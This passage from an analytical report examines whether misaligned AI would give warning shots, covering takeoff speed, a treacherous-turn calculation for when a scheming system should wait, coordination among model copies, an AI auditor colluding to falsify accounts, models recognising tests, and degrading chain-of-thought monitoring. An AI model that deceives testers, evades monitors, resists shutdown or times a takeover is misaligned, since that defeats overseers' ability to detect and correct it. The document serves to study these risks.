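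Developers may also see and understand fewer of each new generation's failures, even if it fails as often as the last. OpenAI studies how its models behave in unfamiliar situations mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

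### Whether haste slows the takeoff

Altman expects a short timeline to go with a slow takeoff, while Forethought expects it to go with a fast one. Both could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Altman's claim is about what a company causes by moving faster while the technology stays the same, which is what someone deciding whether to speed up needs to know. Forethought's is about what people should infer about the technology when AI arrives early, which is what matters for estimating how many late warnings to expect on a short timeline.

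Spending since 2023 has reduced one kind of overhang. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and note that power, capital or the growth of the economy may soon limit further increases. As companies approach those limits, they have less room for a sudden surge in spending.

Critics think OpenAI's investments contradict its argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* (2024) asks why someone who fears an overhang would try to expand the world's supply of chips. Its writer later added that the company secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Companies can move chips from one use to another much faster than they can build new ones, which weakens the possible reply that chips in constant use are no overhang. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its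 research compute used to run AI coders internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the overhang a pause would create today. If companies stopped large training runs for six months and the supply of chips kept growing at the same rate, they would resume with about 1.8 times as many chips. On the slope above, that is worth about 4 points on Epoch's index, whereas ordinary progress in training compute and algorithms would add 16 to 18 points in a year. A short pause would thus produce a modest jump, smaller than a few months of normal progress, but a ban of many years might produce a very large one, so the overhang argument is much stronger against long bans.

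Takeoff speed also depends on whether AI can speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplified model it occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort | About 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
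| Research gain | Rise in research productivity when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index | About 9%, from reports of how much AI helps engineers |
| Capability gain | Rise in the index for each unit of growth (in logarithms) in algorithmic efficiency | About 6.5 points |

The product is about 0.6. An improvement that makes algorithms 1% more efficient would eventually cause a further improvement of 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Feedback of this size speeds up progress but dies out without new inputs. Acceleration would sustain itself only if the research gain reached about 15%.

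The gap between the current 9% and the 15% threshold offers limited reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they see ample evidence that the research gain is rising. Engineers at AI companies report larger benefits than before, though these are their own estimates. The threshold also depends on the inputs. Another estimate cited in the paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research effort has still only tripled, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. If research effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, as the jump in internal AI coding suggests, the threshold rises above 15%. The published numbers are too uncertain to tell confidently which side of the threshold the industry is on.

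Even if the index rose steadily for years, there would be little reason to expect it to keep the same pace through takeoff, when the smooth-scaling argument most depends on it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate theoretical model, implies that AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and at no particular level of capability. Rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, too. The model also implies that companies that share improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is.

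Spending on chips uses up an overhang, but it also eases the shortage of compute for experiments, which is one of the bottlenecks that could keep AI from accelerating its own development. A software breakthrough would have more effect in a world with more chips, because better algorithms increase what every existing chip can do. The 2026 evidence thus fits Forethought's view better than Altman's, but it does not refute his causal claim, since nobody can observe what takeoff would have looked like if companies had held back.

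In 2023 Altman already expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly, which fits poorly with a strategy that depends on having time near the end. In the 2026 interview he called AGI "pretty close" and said that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful. A short timeline with a faster takeoff is further from the combination he had called safest.

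OpenAI's reasons for speed have changed as well. Pachocki, writing in September 2026, does not mention compute overhang. His strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. He expects the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors, but he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares safety standards. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already left open whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches that stage. A slowdown at that point would provide the extra time during takeoff that hurrying was meant to gain in the 2023 argument.

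## The case that the dangerous failure gives no warning on any timeline

A longer or smoother run-up to transformative AI helps only if dangerous systems misbehave while people can still stop them. Some researchers doubt that they will, and expect a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well until it thinks it can win. Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If these researchers are right, extra years would not bring the failure forward, because the system would wait longer.

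People who hold this view can still accept that AI will fail in other ways, such as chatbots inventing facts and agents deleting files. They claim that if an AI system tries to take power from people, the first attempt anyone sees may be one that nobody can reverse.

### Why a capable system might wait

A treacherous turn requires a system whose goals reach beyond its current task, so that it has a use for power later. The system must also understand that people are watching and will retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaves, and be able to judge roughly how likely it is to succeed.

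Such a system might wait if the better odds of a later attempt outweigh the risk of not lasting until then. Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability *p*, and a failed attempt would permanently end the system's chances. If it waits, it has a probability *s* of lasting until a better moment with its goals unchanged, when an attempt would succeed with probability *q*. If it cares only about eventually succeeding, it should wait whenever *s* × *q* exceeds *p*. With a 10% chance today, a 50% chance of lasting and a 90% chance later, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success, so it should wait. With the same odds for each attempt, it should act now only if its chance of lasting were below about 11%.

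This comparison does not depend directly on the date, so a system facing these odds would wait whether that took two years or twenty. Calendar time matters only because more years may bring more rounds of retraining, each of which could change the system's goals or replace the system.

Ordinary training could produce the waiting behavior. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model called Alex that understands how its designers built it and how they think. Because human judgment has systematic errors, people sometimes reward deceit more highly than honesty, so Alex can earn more by secretly manipulating them. Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe at all times, but this incentive lasts only as long as people control the rewards.

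Carlsmith's 2021 report adds a reason to expect a misaligned system to behave well in tests. If the system has long-term goals, it would want its developer to deploy it, since deployment gives it more influence. It would therefore try to show testers whatever they were looking for. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to do this badly, much as children tell lies that adults easily spot. But testers who catch these systems may still fail to catch much more capable ones.

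He also raises the possibility that the understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power is closely related to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught. This undermines the smooth-scaling argument because, if the second ability follows soon after the first, the period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could be very short, or might never occur, even if overall AI capability grows gradually.

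### Many copies of one system

If the world contained many different AI systems, some might be impatient or foolish enough to act too soon. Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that this might not happen because he expects most advanced systems in use to be very similar, especially in how well they are aligned.

Hubinger's first reason is that training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies and adapt them to different jobs. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train their own. Those that do train their own, such as a government unwilling to depend on a rival country's AI, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build the next, which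 will tend to pass on its alignment, good or bad. Smaller and more reckless developers will eventually be able to build an equivalent system, but Hubinger expects the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

If advanced AI systems are much alike, nearly all of them will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. A misaligned system in a varied population has reasons to strike early, because another system with different goals might move first or replace it. If the other systems share its goals, it has no rival to beat and loses little if one of them replaces it, so they can all wait for the best moment and act together. Hubinger thinks recovery from a joint attempt would probably be impossible.

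He concluded that developers must get the first advanced system right when they build it, and can't rely on correcting it afterwards. This would hold even if takeoff were slow and many organizations took part.

The commenter who raised the earlier objection to Hubinger about definitions also doubted that similar AI systems would have similar aims. The commenter expected systems to share algorithms but to be fine-tuned, or adapted to particular tasks, on different data, and thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does rather than changing its underlying goals.

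The critic then asked why systems that go wrong should all go wrong in the same way. Hubinger answered that exact copies will have the same goals, and that a misaligned system that helps build its successor can influence the successor's goals. He added that even systems trained separately by the same process will usually pursue similar simple approximations of what their developers wanted.

One commenter pointed out that competing designs tend to converge. Nearly all fighter planes in the First World War were biplanes, and nearly all in the Second were metal monoplanes. Another replied that the United States developed two different atomic bombs at the same time, and both worked. A third imagined developers using several training methods, one for chatbots and another for agents that make money for companies. These systems might not understand each other well enough to cooperate, and if any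 of them misbehaved, people would have reason to suspect the rest.

Similarity does not guarantee cooperation. The critic noted that people are also very similar to each other, yet they cheat and fight, partly because each wants things for themselves. Two identical AI systems could conflict for the same reason if each wanted power for itself. Hubinger thought that copies would still cooperate.

The industry of 2026 only partly matches Hubinger's picture. Several companies train leading models separately, so no single system dominates. But each company runs enormous numbers of copies of a few models, and the companies use broadly similar methods. Copies of one company's models can work together, as OpenAI's agents did in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though that attack came to light within days. For Hubinger's argument to apply, a single developer's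 systems would have to be able to succeed on their own.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

The critic accepted that sudden jumps in capability would mean fewer warnings, but saw no reason why similarity between AI systems should have the same effect. The critic thought Hubinger was assuming a jump in what AI systems can do together, from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated treacherous turn, and argued that the usual reasons to expect gradual progress in individual systems should apply to groups of them too.

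The critic listed five ways a warning could still come, and Hubinger responded to most of them.

| How a warning could come | Does similarity among systems make it less likely? |
|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to have clear aims does something bad, which shows that stronger ones built the same way would deceive people | The critic thought not. Hubinger was unsure what to make of this case and would not call it a warning about deception. |
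| A misaligned system tries to deceive people and gets caught | The critic thought not, unless there is a jump. Hubinger thought so, because a joint attempt is harder to botch. |
| A competent misaligned system that is about to lose its place to a new one tries a plan that it expects to fail | The critic thought not, unless there is a jump. Hubinger thought so, because the replacement would probably share its goals. |
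| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | Both thought not. Hubinger would not count this as a warning shot, since no harm has occurred. |
| Another AI system exposes the misaligned one | The critic agreed that it does. |

Another commenter defended Hubinger by separating three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually. If the last two develop first, any system with some hope of taking over would also know to wait until it was likely to win. The first attempt would then succeed, even though no ability had improved suddenly.

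The defender compared this to a ship's captain who suspects that the crew may mutiny. The captain probably won't see a failed mutiny before a successful one, because sailors who want to mutiny will keep quiet until enough others have joined them. Their discontent and the number of sailors willing to mutiny can grow a little each day without the captain getting any warning.

The critic agreed that a failed takeover might never precede a successful one, but did not think this mattered much for predicting the future. People often deceive each other over matters much smaller than mutiny, and everyone knows it. The critic expected the same of AI systems and thought only a jump would prevent it. The defender objected that a system caught cheating its owners would usually lose more than it gained, because they would shut it down. The defender allowed exceptions, such as a system with a short-term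 goal it could achieve before anyone noticed, or one that used stolen money to place a copy of itself out of reach.

To clarify the disagreement, the defender suggested putting probabilities on warnings of different sizes. The critic did so, assuming that progress involves no sudden jump and that developers have still not solved the problem when AI systems able to deliberately cause damage on that scale are doing a significant amount of work.

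| Kind of warning | Example | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it appears to be holding it | Already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system running a company embezzles money | 90% |
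| Major, and huge news | An AI system blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone, including its designers | 60% |
| An attempted takeover that fails | An AI system tries to release a pandemic that would kill everyone | 20% |

The critic called the last figure little more than a refusal to rule the event out. The figure excludes cases in which one AI system stops another's takeover, because people would already have lost control by then.

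The defender's ordering of abilities seems to answer the objection that Hubinger's argument needs a jump. But the ordering is an assumption, and the argument fails if a system can attempt serious harm before it can judge its chances well. The argument is strongest for an open bid for power by a system with long-term goals. It is much weaker for everyday deception, where a system may gain something immediately and the risk of punishment is small. For example, a coding agent that cheats on a test to finish its task has no reason to wait for a better moment.

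If a system is waiting for the right moment to act, every copy of it must also avoid revealing the plan. Under constant use, even restraint that almost never fails should eventually fail. People would then have to notice the failure and recognize what it meant, which is harder when it looks like any other malfunction.

### When fewer failures stop being good news

Carlsmith warned that fewer failures may not mean safer systems, because more capable systems can better predict what testers are looking for and which attempts to gain power will fail. People could wrongly conclude that developers had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence and disappeared as the systems got smarter.

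A hypothetical example shows how much a system's ability to hide deception can weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose developers think their fix for deception is equally likely to have worked or failed, and a fixed system passes all their tests 95% of the time. If the system is weak and still deceptive, it might pass 10% of the time, so a pass would raise confidence in the fix from 50% to about 90%. If it is clever and still deceptive, it might pass 80% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence only to about 54%.

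Superficial fixes can make this worse. Suppose an AI system that runs a factory colludes with an AI auditor to falsify the accounts. Relatively weak systems might try this and get caught, which would give people a useful warning. If developers respond only by penalizing the frauds they find, two stronger systems might foresee that an investigator would eventually uncover the scheme, and wait until they no longer had to fear being investigated. The early warning is still fairly likely, since companies have a strong incentive to deploy systems as soon as they are profitable, probably before those systems can see so far ahead. But it may be the last such warning, and developers could mistake the lack of further incidents for a sign that their fix worked.

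Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take a stronger position in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question with "Maybe", but add that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

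Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that danger grows in visible proportion to intelligence. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human ancestors did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI systems may not show any unmistakably alarming behavior while they are still too weak to be dangerous. The primate comparison works better for abilities with a threshold, such as escaping a company's control for good, than for fraud or hacking, where a weaker system can do a smaller amount of the same harm.

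They do describe one way a highly capable system could give a useful warning, in which an international group working under tight supervision finds that its AI system has become smarter than expected and has very nearly escaped. They call this a fantasy under present conditions because no such group exists. Their objection is therefore partly about who would be watching, since a system that misjudged its chances under close supervision could still reveal itself.

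### Why some systems might act too early

The argument that an AI might not wait to act rests on differences between real AI systems and the patient schemer the theory describes. *Preparing for a warning shot* lists several of these differences as reasons to take warnings more seriously, without claiming that warnings are likely.

Companies often retrain and replace their models. A system that expects to have its goals changed or to be replaced before it is strong enough to win has less reason to wait. In the comparison above, its chance of lasting is low, so even a poor chance today may be its best. It might, for example, take over part of a laboratory and give itself computing power in a doomed attempt to achieve its goals. Kokotajlo allowed for such a gamble in 2020 but thought it unlikely.

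But a system that expects to be replaced need not risk an early attempt. If it is confident that it can pass its goals to the next generation, it may prefer to do that quietly. Hubinger expects similar systems to have similar goals, which would make replacement less of a threat. Frequent retraining therefore leads to early attempts only if successive generations differ enough to care which of them is in charge, and know that they differ this much.

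AI abilities are also uneven, so a model may overrate its chances or overlook a constraint. Slow or stalled progress would keep such half-capable systems in use longer. This challenges the defender's claim that good judgment about takeover comes before the ability to attempt one. That judgment is also hard to practice, because a system can't learn from repeated takeover attempts the way it learns to write code.

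The winner's curse is another reason to expect failed attempts. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. If many AI systems consider seizing power and each acts when it thinks its chances are good enough, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances. It will probably fail, and it may well be less intelligent than the others. This argument requires systems that judge their chances differently. If they are nearly identical, as Hubinger expects, their errors will be nearly identical too, and no overconfident system will act early and expose the others.

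In a forum exchange about this argument, one respondent objected that developers also affect which attempt gets through first. Companies try to detect and block bad behavior, and they succeed for a while. If their defenses hold until systems are very capable, the first attempt to get through may come from a system strong enough to win. A strategic system would wait even longer before trying.

In a hypothetical example that illustrates the objection, five generations of AI systems each make one attempt. If nobody blocks them, their chances of success are 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, respectively.

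| Share of attempts that developers block, by generation | Chance that the first unblocked attempt succeeds, if one gets through |
|---|---|
| 50% in every generation | About 13% |
| 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% | About 55% |

Stronger early defenses make the first unblocked attempt more dangerous, though they also reduce the chance that any attempt gets through. They are still worth having, because a company that blocks an attempt learns that its system made one. The public learns of it only if the company tells them, so good containment can turn public warnings into private ones. The number of public warnings may then depend as much on disclosure rules as on how AI systems behave.

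### Evidence that models recognize tests

A treacherous turn requires a system to tell when people are testing it. Researchers can measure this ability now, well before any system could take over.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. The training greatly reduced these actions but did not eliminate them. However, the models' written reasoning showed that they sometimes suspected they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited that reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, and more common when they edited it to weaken the suspicion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing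 the test.

Anthropic found something similar that month when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, some kinds of misbehavior increased. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by independent experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

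None of this shows that a model is waiting to seize power. Tests are often contrived, and models' training data includes a great deal about how researchers test AI, so a model may behave better in an obvious test for the same reason a person does. A model can also behave differently under observation without having a long-term plan.

The results support part of the defender's ordering, since some ability to recognize tests has clearly arrived before the ability to take over. For now they count against the rest, because the models have been recognizing tests openly, in reasoning that researchers could read. People learned of the problem while it was still harmless, so these findings are a warning that later warnings may be lost. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's monitoring suggests that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. If models stop writing that they suspect a test, researchers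 will need another way to find out whether they still suspect one.

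## The case that warnings will not produce an effective response

Even if an AI system's dangers become apparent in time, people may not respond effectively. Those who expect a poor response cite how people have treated earlier warnings, in AI and elsewhere, and the competition between AI developers.

### Eight conditions

The most detailed version of this argument is the list of eight criteria, or conditions, for an effective warning.

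| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now. |
| Timely | It happens while a preventive response is still possible. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive over a short period, so that people share a moment of alarm. |
| Unexpected | It goes far enough beyond what people thought possible to make them reconsider. |
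| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did. |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development and does not leave them wanting more AI. |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready, and well-placed people are arguing for it. |

An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would meet all eight only about 17% of the time, but the conditions aren't independent. A very destructive event would probably also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Other conditions conflict, because experts have usually already warned about an event they consider likely, which makes it less surprising. No one has shown that an event must meet all eight. The conditions are a checklist for spotting weak points, and two of the disasters that people most often imagine as warnings have several of them.

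### An engineered pandemic

The first is a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. It would be sudden and visceral, and it is plausible because current AI systems can already help more people do dangerous work with pathogens. One problem is that it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza began, and tracing a pathogen to its source is easier than proving that its maker used AI.

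Investigators could look for the conversations in which the attacker got help, but only if the AI company had kept them. Companies may keep a conversation for long only if their safeguards flag it as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to block a request may well have failed to flag it too. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could split the work among several accounts and models, or run an open model on private computers, leaving no records with any company.

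A severe pandemic might also fail to prompt a timely response, because governments could spend a year or more coping with it while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

Even if investigators proved that AI was involved in the pandemic, people might want more AI. It would probably help to design vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so companies could present the pandemic as a reason to develop medical AI faster. Governments would sensibly concentrate on stopping the next pandemic, which does little to restrain AI in general. A warning about people misusing AI is also weak evidence about misalignment, and a government could deal with it by restricting what AI systems reveal about pathogens.

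### An attack on infrastructure

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI. When hackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes revealed that they were using agents. Anthropic reported a 2025 espionage campaign in which its Claude model did most of the hacking. But attribution can take time. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, the first accounts did not establish whether AI had played a part.

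How strongly people react to a cyberattack depends less on its sophistication than on how it affects daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, a technically impressive attack that few people outside the security field remember. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers queued for gasoline, the White House became involved, and the company paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

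An AI-driven attack might still fail to surprise anyone. Hackers were attacking infrastructure long before AI agents could help, and experts and films have predicted worse for years. If attacks grow slightly more frequent and damaging each year, there may be no single moment when people decide that something has changed.

Backlash is the most likely weak point. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic publicly asked why it should keep developing models that people could misuse in this way. It answered that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defense. The argument is reasonable because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. Developers can make this more likely by giving the operators of power grids and water systems early access to new models.

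But the same argument applies after an attack of any size, so every cyber incident can become a reason to build stronger models. The argument would stop persuading people only if attackers kept gaining on defenders for long enough that the public no longer believed in AI defenses. Even then, an attack by a hostile state might not produce a backlash against AI, because the public would blame the state.

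### Would anyone recognize the warning?

People who say they will act after a warning shot assume that they will recognize one. Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, which may itself look trivial. If the event had done serious harm, people would call it a disaster. Because one person can see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug, promising to worry after a warning shot doesn't commit anyone to worrying about any particular event.

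Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. It threatened users, sometimes with death, but could not carry out the threats. People found it funny, set its words to music and made memes about it, and Mikhail Parakhin, then in charge of Bing at Microsoft, treated its behavior as a bug to patch. More than a year later, people could bring out the same persona in a Meta model, probably because it had learned from transcripts of the original, but by then this was no longer news.

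Gwern compares AI systems' clumsy attempts at manipulation to a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult. Adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be normal, moral people. Nobody can say the same of AI systems, so these attempts deserve more attention than their results alone would warrant.

Deciding in advance what would count as a warning shot avoids the circularity. The trigger might be an AI system copying itself out of its developer's servers, or evaluators finding that a model can resist shutdown. Some safety advocates suggest showing politicians or military officers a plan for a demonstration and asking them to agree beforehand to act if it succeeds. The officials could still break the agreement, but others would see them do it. Gwern's objection is strong against a vague wait-and-see policy but much weaker against a written commitment with a specific trigger.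 The reaction to Sydney is also weak evidence of how people would treat a system that could carry out its threats.

One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that a disaster becomes a warning only for people who already understand what such a disaster would mean. The campaigner imagines an AI system in charge of intensive care machines that decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

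By contrast, the release of ChatGPT led the campaigner to leave another career and found an advocacy group, because years of thinking about language and computers had made its significance obvious. On this view, advocates should patiently try to persuade people whether or not a warning is coming.

Others value accidents for what engineers can learn from them. Air crash investigators study crashes to find out exactly what went wrong, even though nobody needs convincing that flying should be safe. AI engineers could learn from failures in the same way, so a failure that the public ignores and that changes no law may still make the next system safer.

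### Growing used to failure

Repeated failures can make people less cautious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, but because each shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage. Gwern makes the same point about the Cold War, when officers nearly ordered nuclear attacks several times. Some people see those episodes as evidence of great danger and others as evidence that nuclear war was never going to happen.

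Growing less worried after a run of harmless failures can be reasonable. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of AI failure causes a disaster one time in ten, and a 50% chance that it never does. After ten such failures without a disaster, they should lower the first probability to about 26%. But this reasoning only works while the systems stay the same. If they are becoming more capable, ten harmless escapes by weak agents are little evidence of what would happen if a much stronger one escaped.

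Armed robots may be the clearest current case of normalization. By 2024, drones were hunting individual soldiers in Ukraine. Russian soldiers have since surrendered to robots, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine's defense ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026. Many people would once have found this shocking, but the press has mostly covered it as defense-industry news. Backlash is also unlikely because the Ukrainian military credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, which gives other countries a reason to buy them.

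### How far a disaster would move skeptics

The best direct evidence on how people would react to a disaster comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a forecasting study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

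The researchers also asked participants what they would estimate if particular events did or did not happen by 2030. For each event in the table, the skeptics' median estimate was 0.10% if the event did not happen.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance that it happens | Skeptics' risk estimate if it does | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
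| Escalating warning shots | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots, second version of the question | 0.25% | 1.30% | 17% |
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities, such as replicating and avoiding shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 25% |

In the study, "escalating warning shots" meant two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths. Forum discussions of the study apply the 0.25% figure to escalating incidents with 100,000 deaths, but in the study's results that figure is for the simpler "warning shot" question.

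After a disaster, the typical skeptic would therefore still think catastrophe very unlikely, though three to thirteen times as likely as before. Even 1.30% is far below the concerned group's starting point. The numbers are low partly because catastrophe was defined as human extinction, or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have counted. The groups' medians for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

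People whose estimates change only a little may still support action. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Rosenberg and colleagues also believe that most participants were forecasting everything they expected to be true of a world where the event had happened, including how people would respond. That may be why the concerned group's estimate fell to 17% in one version of the escalating question. They probably expected such a disaster to provoke strong safety measures.

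The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that skeptics typically gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Their median risk estimate would rise to 1% if evaluators found such abilities, or if they learned that superforecasters as a group had changed their minds. A well-documented laboratory result that persuades a few respected skeptics might therefore have as much influence as a disaster. But these medians come from groups of 11 people predicting their own reactions, which people do not always do well, and they made the predictions three years before the AI agent incidents of 2026.

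### Why competitors might race on

Governments and companies might take a warning seriously and still carry on, because each fears that stopping would only let a rival win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two countries to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each gets:

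- *V*, the value of AGI if it is aligned
- *π*, the probability that it is aligned
- *C*, the cost of a global catastrophe to each country if it is misaligned
- *I*, the cost of deploying it
- *S*, the share of the value that goes to the follower

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*C* − *I*, and the follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*C*. The catastrophe term is the same in both because a catastrophe strikes both countries whichever one causes it, so the term cancels when a country compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, no matter how large *C* is.

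Suppose AGI is worth 30, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each country 100 and the chance of alignment is 80%. The leader, which deploys first, expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower expects −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a country that expects its rival to deploy would rather deploy first. Tan calls this the "suicide region". In this example, it covers every value of AGI between 12.5, above which leading is better than following, and 37.5, above which deployment is worthwhile even without a rival.

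Suppose a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would cost 200. The leader's expected payoff is then −26 and the follower's is −40, but leading is still better by 14. The warning has only raised the top of the suicide region from 37.5 to 62.5. In a nuclear standoff, the same news would make each side more cautious, because a country that holds back can expect to survive.

A warning can even speed up the race if each country believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. With *S* = 0, a country prefers to lead when AGI is worth at least [*I* − *C*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)]/*π*<sub>self</sub> to it. For a country that puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 75%, this threshold is 6.25. If the warning doubles *C*, the threshold falls to zero, so the country would deploy an AGI worth nothing to it to stop its rival from deploying one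 it considers more dangerous.

The effect of a warning thus depends on what it changes.

| What changes in the example | Lowest value of AGI at which a country would rather lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 |
| The cost of catastrophe doubles | 12.5 |
| Both countries' chance of alignment falls from 80% to 50% | 20 |
| The cost of catastrophe doubles, and each country trusts its own AI more (80% against 75%) | Falls from 6.25 to 0 |
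| The cost of catastrophe doubles, and a country trusts its own AI less (75% against 80%) | Rises from 20 to about 26.7 |
| The leader loses a deposit of 200 if its AI is misaligned | 62.5 |
| The follower receives 40% of the value | 62.5 |

The last two rows show Tan's proposed remedies, private liability and sharing the prize. Each raises the threshold to the level that is best for the two countries together. Tan concludes that a warning shot will matter only if it is severe enough to make the players and regulators adopt measures like these. In his equations the leader pays for misalignment, but in his description it loses the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The loss is then certain, so a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, which makes the idea more practical than it first appears.

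### Testing the race model

Tan treats a warning mainly as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. Most real warnings would be news about how likely one is, which does affect the race. If AGI were worth 30, both countries would no longer prefer to lead if they thought the chance of alignment was below one third. But this effect is weak when AGI is worth much more. At a value of 1,000, they would race unless they thought the chance of alignment was below 1%.

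The model's most important assumption is that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. If both could wait, each would get zero, which is better than −6. Suppose a warning raises the cost of a catastrophe from 50 to 100. Before the warning, the leader would expect to gain 4, so a country would deploy even if it knew that its rival was waiting. After the warning, the leader would expect a loss, so neither country would want to deploy if it were confident that the other wouldn't, and a mutual pause would become possible. The suicide region, where neither country can gain by deploying, is also where a pause would hold best if the countries trusted each other.

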